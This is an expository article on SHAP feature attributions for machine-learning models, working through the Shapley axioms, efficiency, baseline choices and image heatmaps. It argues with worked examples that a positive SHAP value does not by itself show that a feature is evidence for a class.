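# Efficiency and the Sign of SHAP Values: Does a Positive Attribution Mean Evidence for a Class?

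## What a SHAP value is and what efficiency guarantees

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each feature of the input, such as an entry in a loan application or a pixel in a photograph. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most popular of these methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The paper had over 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by the time van Batenburg (2025) went through its theorems line by line in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

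SHAP gives each input feature a positive, negative or zero value, and these values sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 of showing a dog, against a baseline of 0.50 when it has no information from the photograph. The SHAP values of the pixels then sum to exactly 0.45. Game theorists call this property efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and papers on other attribution methods often call it completeness.

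SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to individual classifications before Lundberg and Lee named the approach SHAP (see the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

### Coalitions and orders of entry

Shapley asked how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among people whose contributions depend on one another. The participants are called players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A value function $v$ gives the payoff $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ would earn on its own.

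In SHAP, the players are the features of one input $x$. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their actual values while the rest count as absent. Its payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output, or expected output, under those conditions. The full set $N$ of $d$ features has payoff $v(N) = f(x)$, the output to be explained, and the empty set has payoff $v(\varnothing)$, the baseline.

When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, and it usually differs from one coalition to the next, so a single number per feature has to be some kind of average. Shapley averaged over orders of entry. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much $v$ changes when $i$ arrives. Repeat this for all $d!$ possible orders and take the mean:

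$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same coalition in front of $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in any sequence, and so can the features that follow $i$, which makes $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ orders for each $S$. Collecting equal terms gives the form that most papers print:

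$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

With three features, for instance, a feature's marginal contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, its contribution to each of the other two features alone has weight 1/6, and its contribution to both together has weight 1/3.

Now take an image with two patches, and mask a patch by painting the same fill over it every time. The classifier gives these probabilities for the target class, the class whose score is up for explanation:

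| Visible patches | Class probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Patch 1 only | 0.60 |
| Patch 2 only | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Two patches can enter in only two orders, so the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| Order of entry | Change when patch 1 enters | Change when patch 2 enters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, then patch 2 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.95 − 0.60 = +0.35 | +0.45 |
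| Patch 2, then patch 1 | 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04 | 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Mean (the SHAP value) | +0.03 | +0.42 | +0.45 |

Patch 1 gets +0.03, the mean of two marginal contributions with opposite signs, and patch 2 gets +0.42.

### Four axioms and three properties

Shapley's average is one of several possible averages. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every coalition equally, and its values do not in general sum to the total. The usual axiomatic argument for Shapley's average is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions that look reasonable for any division of credit. In the table, $v$ is measured relative to the baseline, so the empty coalition has value zero.

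| Axiom | Condition | Counterpart among SHAP's properties |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares sum to $v(N)$ | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares | None |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero | Missingness, for a feature that the input lacks; otherwise a consequence of consistency |
| Additivity | A feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each | None; consistency takes its place |

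The uniqueness proof that Sarpong and Commey outline is short enough to work through by hand for the two patches. Measured from 0.50, patch 1 alone has a value of 0.10, patch 2 alone 0.49, and the pair 0.45. This game is the sum of three simpler games. The first has a value of 0.10 whenever patch 1 is visible, and the second has a value of 0.49 whenever patch 2 is visible. The third has a value of −0.14 only when both are visible, because the pair's value is 0.14 less than the sum of the patches' separate values.

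The dummy axiom and efficiency assign the 0.10 to patch 1 and the 0.49 to patch 2. In the last game the patches are interchangeable, so symmetry splits the −0.14 into −0.07 each. Additivity then gives 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 for patch 1 and 0.49 − 0.07 = 0.42 for patch 2. A game with any number of players can be broken up in the same way, so the axioms determine a unique value for each player.

Lundberg and Lee instead consider explanations that add a baseline and one number for each feature that is present, and they ask for three properties. Local accuracy requires this sum to equal $f(x)$. Missingness requires any feature that the input lacks to get zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution in the second is also at least as large.

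They rely for uniqueness on Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces the dummy and additivity axioms with a condition called strong monotonicity. Van Batenburg filled a gap by proving that local accuracy in a model corresponds to efficiency in the game built from it (given missingness), and that consistency, restricted to the features present, corresponds to strong monotonicity. The dummy axiom then follows, because a feature that never changes $v$ has the same marginal contributions as it would in a game worth zero everywhere. Efficiency and symmetry give every player zero in that game, and consistency, applied in both directions, implies that the feature also gets zero in the original game.

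That argument uses symmetry, which is absent from Lundberg and Lee's list. They held that symmetry follows from consistency, but van Batenburg showed by counterexample that it does not. His rule adds the features in one fixed order and gives each its marginal contribution in that order. If either of two features alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 3, the rule gives 1 to one feature and 2 to the other, although they are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives each 1.5. The rule still satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Van Batenburg also found that the formula as Lundberg and Lee printed it can violate local accuracy. In his example, where the input lacks one of three features, the values sum to 1 instead of 2. With symmetry added and the weights corrected, the uniqueness theorem holds.

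### Why the values always add up

The proof of efficiency takes a few lines. Pick any order of entry and number the features by their place in it. Let $S_k$ be the coalition of the first $k$ features, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_d = N$. The marginal contributions along this order sum to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \left[ v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1}) \right] = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

because every intermediate value $v(S_k)$ occurs twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Every other order gives the same total. The Shapley value of each feature is the mean of its marginal contributions over all orders, and the sum of these means is the mean of the totals, which is again $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In the two-patch table both rows already come to 0.45 before any averaging.

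The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the two endpoints. The same proof works for any weighting of the orders, including one that puts all the weight on a single order, so van Batenburg's lopsided rule also satisfies local accuracy. Methods from outside game theory can have a similar property. Sarpong and Commey point out that Integrated Gradients (which accumulates the model's gradient along a path from a reference to the input) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences in activation back through a network) meet a completeness condition of the same form. These methods can still give different values for the same feature.

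The total can also be right when the individual values are rough estimates, so a correct total doesn't show that the estimates have converged. Exact computation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator in Lundberg and Lee's paper, fits the values by weighted linear regression. It gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces the fitted values to sum to the exact difference in $v$ between those two coalitions, however few others are sampled.

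### What stands in for an absent feature

An image classifier trained on complete images has no input for "this pixel is absent", so absent pixels need replacement values, and the choice of these values is part of the definition of $v$. The input, or distribution of inputs, that supplies them is the reference, also called the baseline or background. Three constructions are common, and the "expected output" in the efficiency equation is a different quantity in each.

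With a single reference $r$, absent features take their values from one fixed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The two-patch game is of this type. Here $v(\varnothing) = f(r)$, so the "expected" output is no expectation at all. It is the model's score on one particular image, the fully masked one, and in the example that score is 0.50.

Interventional removal replaces the single reference with a distribution. The absent features take reference values drawn without regard to the features that are present, and $v$ averages the results:

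$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[ f(x_S, R_{\bar S}) \right]$$

The expected output is now the mean of the model's outputs over the reference distribution, which in practice is a background set of examples. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the values from single-reference games, one for each reference in the distribution. For a linear model, a feature $x_j$ with weight $w_j$ gets $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, so when the weight is positive, the sign shows whether the feature is above or below its average.

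A small background set makes this average noisy. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly used 100 references to compute the attribution to the hour of the day and got a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, which is too wide to determine even the sign. Using the whole test set as references narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

Conditional removal averages over the absent features as they are distributed given the features that are present:

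$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

When no features are present, conditional removal has nothing to condition on, so the expected output is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the mean output over the data. Interventional removal has the same baseline if its reference distribution is the data distribution. The two methods then agree on the empty and full coalitions, and therefore on the total to divide among the features. They can differ on the coalitions in between unless the features are independent.

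Merrick and Taly's toy hiring model shows how much SHAP values can differ between interventional and conditional removal. A moving company scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. The model outputs 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, regardless of lifting ability. Men make up 90% of the applicant pool, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the expected output is 0.90, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0.10. Interventional removal assigns all 0.10 to his being male. Conditional removal assigns 0.05 to each feature, because knowing only that an applicant lifts well implies that he is a man, which raises the expected output from 0.90 to 1.

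A second version of the model hires only men who are good lifters. For this version, even the sum of the SHAP values depends on the reference. The same applicant gets an output of 1 in both of the following cases. When the references come from the applicant pool, the expected output is 0.50, so the two values sum to 0.50. When every combination of features is equally likely, the expected output is 0.25, so the values sum to 0.75. Efficiency holds in both cases.

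Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional removal. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, they approximate them by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the definition into interventional removal. If the model is also linear, the calculation needs only a single reference, the average input. All three versions are called SHAP values. The independence assumption is poor for images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and interventional removal gives the classifier composites unlike real photographs.

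### From SHAP values to red and blue pixels

When SHAP is applied to an image, the players can be individual pixels or regions. They are pixels in *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example*, a notebook in the SHAP software library's documentation. The network in the notebook classifies handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the game has 784 players. The software takes the expectation over a reference set of 100 randomly drawn training images. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and each output defines a separate game with its own value function, so every pixel has ten SHAP values.

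For photographs, the players are usually superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels that are kept or removed together. Van Batenburg illustrates this with a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels cut into four quarters, where an absent quarter turns black. This reduces the number of coalitions from $2^{65{,}536}$ to 16.

SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* applies the same idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The user can mask a region by blurring it or by inpainting, which fills it in from the surrounding pixels. The user also limits the number of model evaluations, and a higher limit gives finer superpixels. The notebook recommends 300 to 500 evaluations and goes up to 5,000 for a detailed map.

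Neither blurring nor inpainting fills the masked regions with a neutral blank. A blurred fill comes from the photograph itself, so each photograph has its own baseline. With inpainting, the fill for one region also depends on which other regions are visible, whereas the two-patch game keeps the fill constant. The notebook prints the baselines of all 1,000 classes for a photograph of an egret. On the fully masked image, one class scores about 0.20 and all the others score below 0.02.

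The plotting function in SHAP takes one array of values for each output being explained, with an entry for every pixel and colour channel. A copy of the function's code on the website of the software-security company Snyk shows that it then adds up the channels to get one signed number per pixel before assigning colours. If a pixel has a positive value in one channel and an equal negative value in another, it ends up at zero and looks irrelevant.

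Next the code takes the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values across all the images and classes in the figure, and runs the colour scale from minus that limit to plus that limit. Positive values appear red, negative values blue, and values near zero transparent. Values beyond the limit get the full colour. Since all the panels share one scale, pale red in one class's panel may only mean that another class has much larger values. The code also prints the original image in faint grey behind each map.

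When such a plot of the two-patch image shows only the target class, patch 2 is deep red and patch 1 is a barely visible pink, about 7% of the way up the scale. Both values are positive, and they add up to the 0.45.

The SHAP library's README, reproduced in the tutorial *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, says: "Red pixels increase the model's output while blue pixels decrease the output." The notebook on photographs goes further, attributing the label "American egret", rather than crane, heron or flamingo, to a bump over the bird's neck and citing the red superpixels there. A reader could easily go on to treat red regions as evidence for a class and blue regions as evidence against it.

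Patch 1 is red because its SHAP value, +0.03, is positive, but the value becomes negative if the same four probabilities are first converted to log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$). This makes it difficult to conclude from the color that the patch is evidence for the class.

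## The case for reading the sign as support or opposition

Patch 1's value of +0.03 means that uncovering the patch raised the class probability on average. This is true of the classifier even though the patch's value is negative in log-odds, and the case for reading red as support and blue as opposition starts from it.

SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so patch 2's +0.42 means 42 percentage points of probability, and a value in the bicycle-rental model is a number of bicycles. The values also add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline, so Lundberg and Lee can present them as steps from the baseline to the output, with the sign giving the direction of each step.

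Lundberg and Lee also treat the explanation as a small model in its own right:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. In this linear model, switching on a feature with a positive $\phi_i$ raises the output, as with a positive coefficient in any linear regression. $g$ matches the classifier exactly on the complete image and on the fully masked one, but the two can differ when only some features are present. For the two patches, $g$ gives 0.53 with only patch 1 visible and 0.92 with only patch 2 visible, while the classifier gives 0.60 and 0.99.

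SHAP values are also consistent, meaning that a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. Suppose a retrained classifier gives the two-patch image 0.98 instead of 0.95 when both patches are visible, and the other three probabilities stay the same. Patch 1 now lowers the score by only 0.01 when it enters second, and its SHAP value rises from 0.03 to 0.045. Without consistency, an attribution method could give a feature less credit after the model came to rely on it more.

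Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP values agreed with human intuition better than several earlier methods did. That is a reason to expect people to find the values natural, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on the studies.

### Additive models

The sign has an exact meaning when the model is additive, which means that its output is a constant plus a separate term for each feature:

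$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j)$$

Under interventional removal, each present feature contributes its actual term and each absent feature contributes the average of its term over the reference distribution:

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[g_j(R_j)]$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, only its own term changes, from the average to the actual value. The marginal contribution is therefore $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(R_i)]$ for every coalition, and the mean of identical numbers is that same number:

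$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(R_i)]$$

A positive value means the feature's term is higher for this input than on average. Removing the feature from the complete input would also lower the expected output by exactly $\phi_i$.

In a linear model $g_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$, which gives the formula $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Take a rent model that adds 12 euros per square metre of floor area. A flat of 60 square metres, in a city where the average is 70, gets a SHAP value of −120 euros for its area. More space raises the rent in this model, and the value is negative because this flat has less space than average. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept as the base value in their linear formula. This must be a slip, since the values add up to the output only if the base is the mean output.)

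If a model is additive in one feature, that can be enough to read the sign of that feature's SHAP values as support or opposition, even if other features interact. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, studied models built from many small decision trees, with some or all features entering additively. He showed that, for such a feature, the SHAP dependence plot, which shows the feature's SHAP values across many inputs, is the same up to a vertical shift as the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output as the feature varies. The shape of the curve comes from the model, but where it crosses zero, and therefore the sign of each SHAP value, also depends on the reference data.

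The result for additive models requires interventional removal. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, work out the conditional SHAP values for a model with two correlated features and a product term. Dropping the product term leaves the simplest additive model, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. If both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, conditional removal gives

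$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 2$, the first feature gets −0.1, although its own term is 0.5 above average. When it enters first, it raises the expected output by 0.9, partly because it also raises the expected value of $x_2$. When it enters second, it lowers the expected output by 1.1, because the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 2$ was 1.6. The attribution is negative because $x_1$ is below that expected value, although no term in the model's formula lowers the score.

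### When every average agrees

Image classifiers aren't additive in their pixels, so reading the sign as support or opposition requires a condition that allows for interactions. One sufficient condition is that adding the feature to any coalition never lowers $v$.

To prove this, write $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ for the marginal contribution, and let $p(\pi)$ be any probability distribution over the orders of entry. The corresponding average is

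$$\phi_i^{p} = \sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, \Delta_i(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi})$$

The weights $p(\pi)$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so this average lies between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. If no marginal contribution is negative, the average can't be negative either. By the same argument, the average can't be positive if the feature never raises $v$. The SHAP value is the case where every order has probability $1/d!$. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the set of allocations produced by all possible choices of $p$ the Weber set.

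Consistency leads to the same conclusion for SHAP values. In a game where feature $i$ never changes $v$, its SHAP value is zero. If all its marginal contributions in the real game are at least zero, consistency requires its SHAP value to be at least as large as in that game, and therefore at least zero.

Conversely, the sign is independent of the averaging rule only when the marginal contributions don't conflict. Every coalition without feature $i$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in some order. If $i$ raises $v$ for one coalition and lowers it for another, putting all the weight on an order for the first makes $i$'s share positive, and putting all the weight on an order for the second makes it negative.

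Patch 2 meets the condition, with contributions of +0.35 and +0.49, but patch 1 does not, with +0.10 and −0.04. Patch 1's share turns negative once the order in which it enters second has more than about 71% of the weight. This also explains why changing to log-odds affected only patch 1's sign. With a single reference, an increasing change of scale can't turn a rise in $v$ into a fall, so patch 2 keeps its sign. For patch 1, the change enlarges the fall relative to the rise.

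Checking the condition is easy for an image divided into four quarters, where 16 evaluations of the model give all eight marginal contributions of each quarter. In the digit example, each of the 784 pixels has $2^{783}$ marginal contributions. A sample of coalitions can show that the condition fails, but not that it holds. Software that samples orders of entry already computes marginal contributions, though, so it could report what share of them was negative, which a single colour per pixel doesn't show.

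### Efficiency as the main attraction

Il Idrissi and colleagues title one section of their paper "Efficiency is all you need". They start by observing that a game with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalition values, which any allocation rule has to condense into $d$ numbers. The Shapley axioms constrain only how the values are condensed, not which value function to use, and no allocation rule can correct a poorly chosen value function.

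On this view, symmetry and additivity do little to justify an explanation of a model. Efficiency matters more because it connects the numbers to the quantity the user wants to explain. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest that SHAP became appealing mainly because it decomposes a prediction, and less because of Shapley's particular way of averaging. They recommend first choosing the quantity of interest, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are present, and then an efficient allocation. They regard the value function as the most important choice.

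This is a good argument for reading SHAP values as parts of a score, but a weaker one for reading their signs, because efficient rules can disagree about the sign even for a feature that never lowers the score. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of efficient rules, the Harsanyi set, that shows how this can happen. These rules divide up each coalition's separate gain or loss, called its dividend. For the two patches, the dividends are the 0.10, 0.49 and −0.14 from the uniqueness proof. A rule can split each dividend among the coalition's members in any non-negative proportions, and equal proportions give the Shapley value.

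Suppose three patches of a photograph each show enough of a dog for the classifier to give a score of 1, and the score is 0 when none is visible. The dividends are +1 for each patch, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three together. A Harsanyi rule may assign patch 1 the full −1 from each of its pairs and none of the final +1. Patch 1 then gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although adding it to a coalition never lowers the score. The other two patches get 2 between them, so the total is still 1. The Shapley value gives each patch 1/3. It avoids the negative sign here because it averages over the orders in which patches can be added, which efficiency alone doesn't require.

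### Three claims under one colour

The wording in papers and documentation varies more than the colours do. The README's caption refers to the model's output, while the tutorial *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* states that "Red pixels increase the probability of a class being predicted". The two statements differ when the output is a logit, a class score before it is converted into a probability. A pixel that raises the logit for "dog" by 1 and the logit for "wolf" by 3 can make "dog" less probable.

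*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to answer lay people's questions about explanations. The model's prompt includes the probability version, saying that in SHAP red pixels "increase the probability of the particular class" and blue pixels decrease it. Christoph Molnar is more careful in his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*. He defines feature attribution by how much each feature changed the prediction, "negatively or positively", and adds that for methods such as SHAP the interpretation is always relative to the baseline.

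Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) state in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that, for signed pixel attributions in general, a negative value "indicates that removing the pixel increases the target class probability". Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *The Directed Prediction Change* that positive values "provide supporting evidence" for the score and negative values provide "contradicting evidence". For SHAP and other methods with a baseline, they define support as an increase in the score relative to the baseline.

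These texts contain three claims, and the two-patch image separates them:

| Claim | Quantity that must be positive | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature raised the score on average | The mean of its marginal contributions | +0.03 | +0.42 |
| Removing the feature would lower the score | Its marginal contribution to all the other features together | −0.04 | +0.35 |
| The feature is evidence for the class | Its weight of evidence, which compares how probable it is with and without the class | Unknown | Unknown |

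A positive SHAP value always means that the feature raises the model's output on average, by Shapley's definition. The average is over the orders in which features can be added, and it is relative to a reference. Captions tend to omit both qualifications.

Removing a feature from the complete input lowers the score only if the feature's marginal contribution is positive when it enters last. That contribution has a weight of $1/d$ in the SHAP value, or about 0.13% for one pixel among 784, so the other coalitions can easily outweigh it. For example, patch 1 has a positive SHAP value, but removing it from the complete image raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99.

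When the model is additive, a feature's average contribution equals the effect of removing it. Iselborn and colleagues use a related property called Sensitivity-N, which requires the attributions of any N features to sum to the drop in the score when baseline values replace those features. If it holds for N = 1, each attribution equals the effect of removing that feature. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients have the property for every N when the model is linear. For a nonlinear model, efficiency guarantees it only when N is the total number of features. A weaker condition, that adding a feature never lowers $v$, is enough to ensure that the feature's average contribution and its contribution when added last don't have opposite signs.

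The claim about evidence can't be checked from the classifier's scores alone. Iselborn and colleagues tested explanations of models that classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Someone who sees a region marked as supporting evidence for "malignant" will probably take it as a sign of disease in the patient. But suppose a classifier has learned to raise the malignant score whenever a ruler lies beside the lesion, because most of the lesions doctors measured in its training images were malignant. The ruler's pixels get positive SHAP values, which correctly describe the classifier. In a clinic where staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, however, the ruler is not evidence of cancer.

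## Why a correct total does not settle the sign of each part

Efficiency is a single equation, which for the two-patch image requires the two values to sum to 0.45. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it, including +0.03 and +0.42, −0.30 and +0.75, and +0.60 and −0.15. Because the total is positive, at least one value must be positive, but efficiency places no other constraint on the signs. For an image of 784 pixels, the equation leaves 783 values free.

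Most of these pairs are unrelated to the classifier, but even pairs computed directly from its scores can give the same patch opposite signs. The two orders of entry give (+0.10, +0.35) and (−0.04, +0.49), so patch 1 would be red on a map of the first pair and blue on a map of the second.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests seeing efficiency as part of the framing of the attribution problem. Dividing the 0.45 among the patches already assumes that the parts will sum to 0.45. A correct sum is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it isn't a reason to think that a red patch supports the class.

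### What the average hides

Adding patch 1 raises the score by 0.03 on average, but adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score by 0.04. Only the −0.04 describes the patch's effect on the input the classifier received, and the average doesn't show it.

With two features, a feature's SHAP value equals its last-step contribution (the change when it enters last) minus half the interaction between the features. If the features don't interact, the two numbers are equal. For the two patches, the interaction is the −0.14 from the uniqueness proof. Patch 1 has a last-step contribution of −0.04, so its SHAP value is −0.04 + 0.07 = +0.03. The sign reverses because half the interaction is also negative and is larger in magnitude than the last-step contribution.

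Some researchers colour their maps by last-step contributions instead. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) removes one region at a time from an otherwise complete photograph, and colours the region red if it is "evidence for the class" and blue if it is evidence against it. In its map of a tabby cat for the GoogLeNet network, the ear is deep red and large parts of the face are blue. Patch 1 would be blue on such a map but is faintly pink on a SHAP plot, so a reader who assumes the colours mean the same thing in both will misread one of them.

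The same reversal occurs in photographs. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a region a contextual distractor if it lowers the target-class logit when added to the rest of the image. They divided photographs into 7 by 7 patches and summed the SHAP values of the patches covering each object. In a photograph of a stove, the fire had a total of +3.60, but adding it to a selection of other patches that already gave a stove logit of 9.00 lowered the logit by 1.19. In a photograph of a flagpole, the flag had a total of +3.76, but adding it to a selection with a similarly high flagpole logit lowered that logit by 2.82. Both objects raised the logit when little else was visible.

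These cases show that the reversal happens in ordinary photographs, but not how often, because Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions whose mean contribution was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. This left 354 regions for one network and 108 for another.

They also produced the effect deliberately by training a network to tell dogs, cats and birds apart after adding a red marker to every dog image and 30% of the cat images. On cat images, the marker raised the cat logit when few other patches were visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. A plausible reason is that no bird image had a marker. On its own, a marker makes a cat more likely than a bird, but next to a clearly visible cat it mostly makes a dog more likely. An average over both situations therefore can't describe the marker's effect in either one.

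### What singles out Shapley's average

If efficiency doesn't determine the sign, other axioms must. Each rule in the table except Shapley's breaks exactly one of the four.

| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions, patch 1 first | +0.10 | +0.35 | 0.45 | Symmetry |
| Marginal contributions, patch 2 first | −0.04 | +0.49 | 0.45 | Symmetry |
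| Equal shares for all features that ever change $v$ | +0.225 | +0.225 | 0.45 | Additivity |
| Last-step contribution of each patch | −0.04 | +0.35 | 0.31 | Efficiency |
| Shapley value | +0.03 | +0.42 | 0.45 | None |

In the uniqueness proof, the other axioms assign +0.10 to patch 1 and +0.49 to patch 2, and symmetry then splits the remaining −0.14 equally. Patch 1 would turn negative if it were assigned more than 0.10 of that loss. An equal split is fair among people when nothing distinguishes their roles, but fairness doesn't apply to pixels, and a viewer may well see a reason for an unequal split. Suppose patch 2 shows a dog's head and patch 1 shows a leash, which helps the classifier only when the head is hidden. It would then be natural to assign the whole loss to the leash, which would get −0.04.

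Sundararajan and Najmi consider symmetry a natural requirement that needs little defence, and as a neutral default it is hard to improve on. But what counts as neutral depends on how someone has cut up the image. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that duplicating a feature changes the values of the other features, even when the model's behaviour on real data stays the same. The same argument can reverse a sign. Suppose the software cuts patch 2 into three pieces, any one of which affects the classifier as much as the whole patch. There are now four players, and patch 1 enters before all three pieces in only a quarter of the orders:

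$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.10) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-0.04) = -0.005$$

The total is still 0.45 and the photograph hasn't changed, but patch 1 is now blue.

Additivity has a weaker justification in game theory than symmetry does. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without additivity, one could give zero to every feature that never changes $v$ and equal shares to all the others. Every feature with a nonzero share would then have the sign of the total, so the signs would carry no information.

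Sundararajan and Najmi give additivity a better defence in machine learning. A random forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so it makes sense to average their attributions too. Kumar and colleagues accept that meaningful attributions to an additive model require the axiom, but their complaint is about models that aren't additive. For a product of independent features with mean zero, $f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, the expected output is zero if any feature is absent. Each feature therefore gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. With two features at −2 and −3, the output is 6 and each gets +3. If the second feature changes to +3, the output becomes −6 and each gets −3, so the first feature's SHAP value changes sign although the feature is still −2.

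Efficiency partly determines the sign. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) write the SHAP value as the plain mean of $d$ numbers, one for each coalition size that the feature can join, and trace the equal weights to the efficiency axiom. With two patches, if each patch's contribution when it enters second has weight $w$, their values sum to $0.59 - 0.28w$, which equals 0.45 only when $w$ is one half. With a weight of 0.8, patch 1 would get −0.012 and patch 2 +0.378, and the total would be too small.

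So among rules that weight coalitions only by their size, the one that satisfies efficiency makes patch 1 positive. This is the closest connection between efficiency and sign, but it gives little support for reading a positive value as evidence for the class. The weight is one half because the attributions have to add up to the correct total. Nobody has shown that the classifier's response to a nearly empty image matters as much to the viewer as its response to a nearly complete one.

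Kwon and Zou drop efficiency and learn the weights from data. In their examples with two correlated features and a linear model, ranking by SHAP values often puts the less influential feature first, where influence means how well a feature alone recovers the prediction. But the ranking uses absolute values, so these results don't show whether other weights would give better signs.

### Two unique answers

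Papers on SHAP often cite the uniqueness theorem as a reason to trust the values. Sundararajan and Najmi object that every definition of $v$ has its own unique Shapley value, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of the many Shapley-based methods over another.

They had also noticed, before van Batenburg, that Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem lacks symmetry. Their counterexample applies the same kind of fixed-order rule to the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where each feature is independently 0 most of the time and all three equal 1 in the input to explain. The Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives almost nothing to the first two and almost 1 to the third, because the product is likely to stay at 0 until the last feature is present. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the product, so no order gives a negative share, and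 the example concerns only the sizes of the values, not their signs.

Even reordering the same calculation can change the sizes of the attributions. Deep SHAP, a method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, applies Shapley's rule layer by layer. With a reference of all zeros, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if a network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. Both networks compute the same function, and their attributions have the same total.

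Signs can differ even between methods that satisfy efficiency, additivity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features are continuous, as pixel intensities are. They prove uniqueness for two of them by adding further axioms. Single-reference SHAP is the only method that also has demand monotonicity, which means that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the model's output never falls as the feature rises. Integrated Gradients is the only one that also has proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. (Both results also assume that the attributions don't depend on the features' units.)

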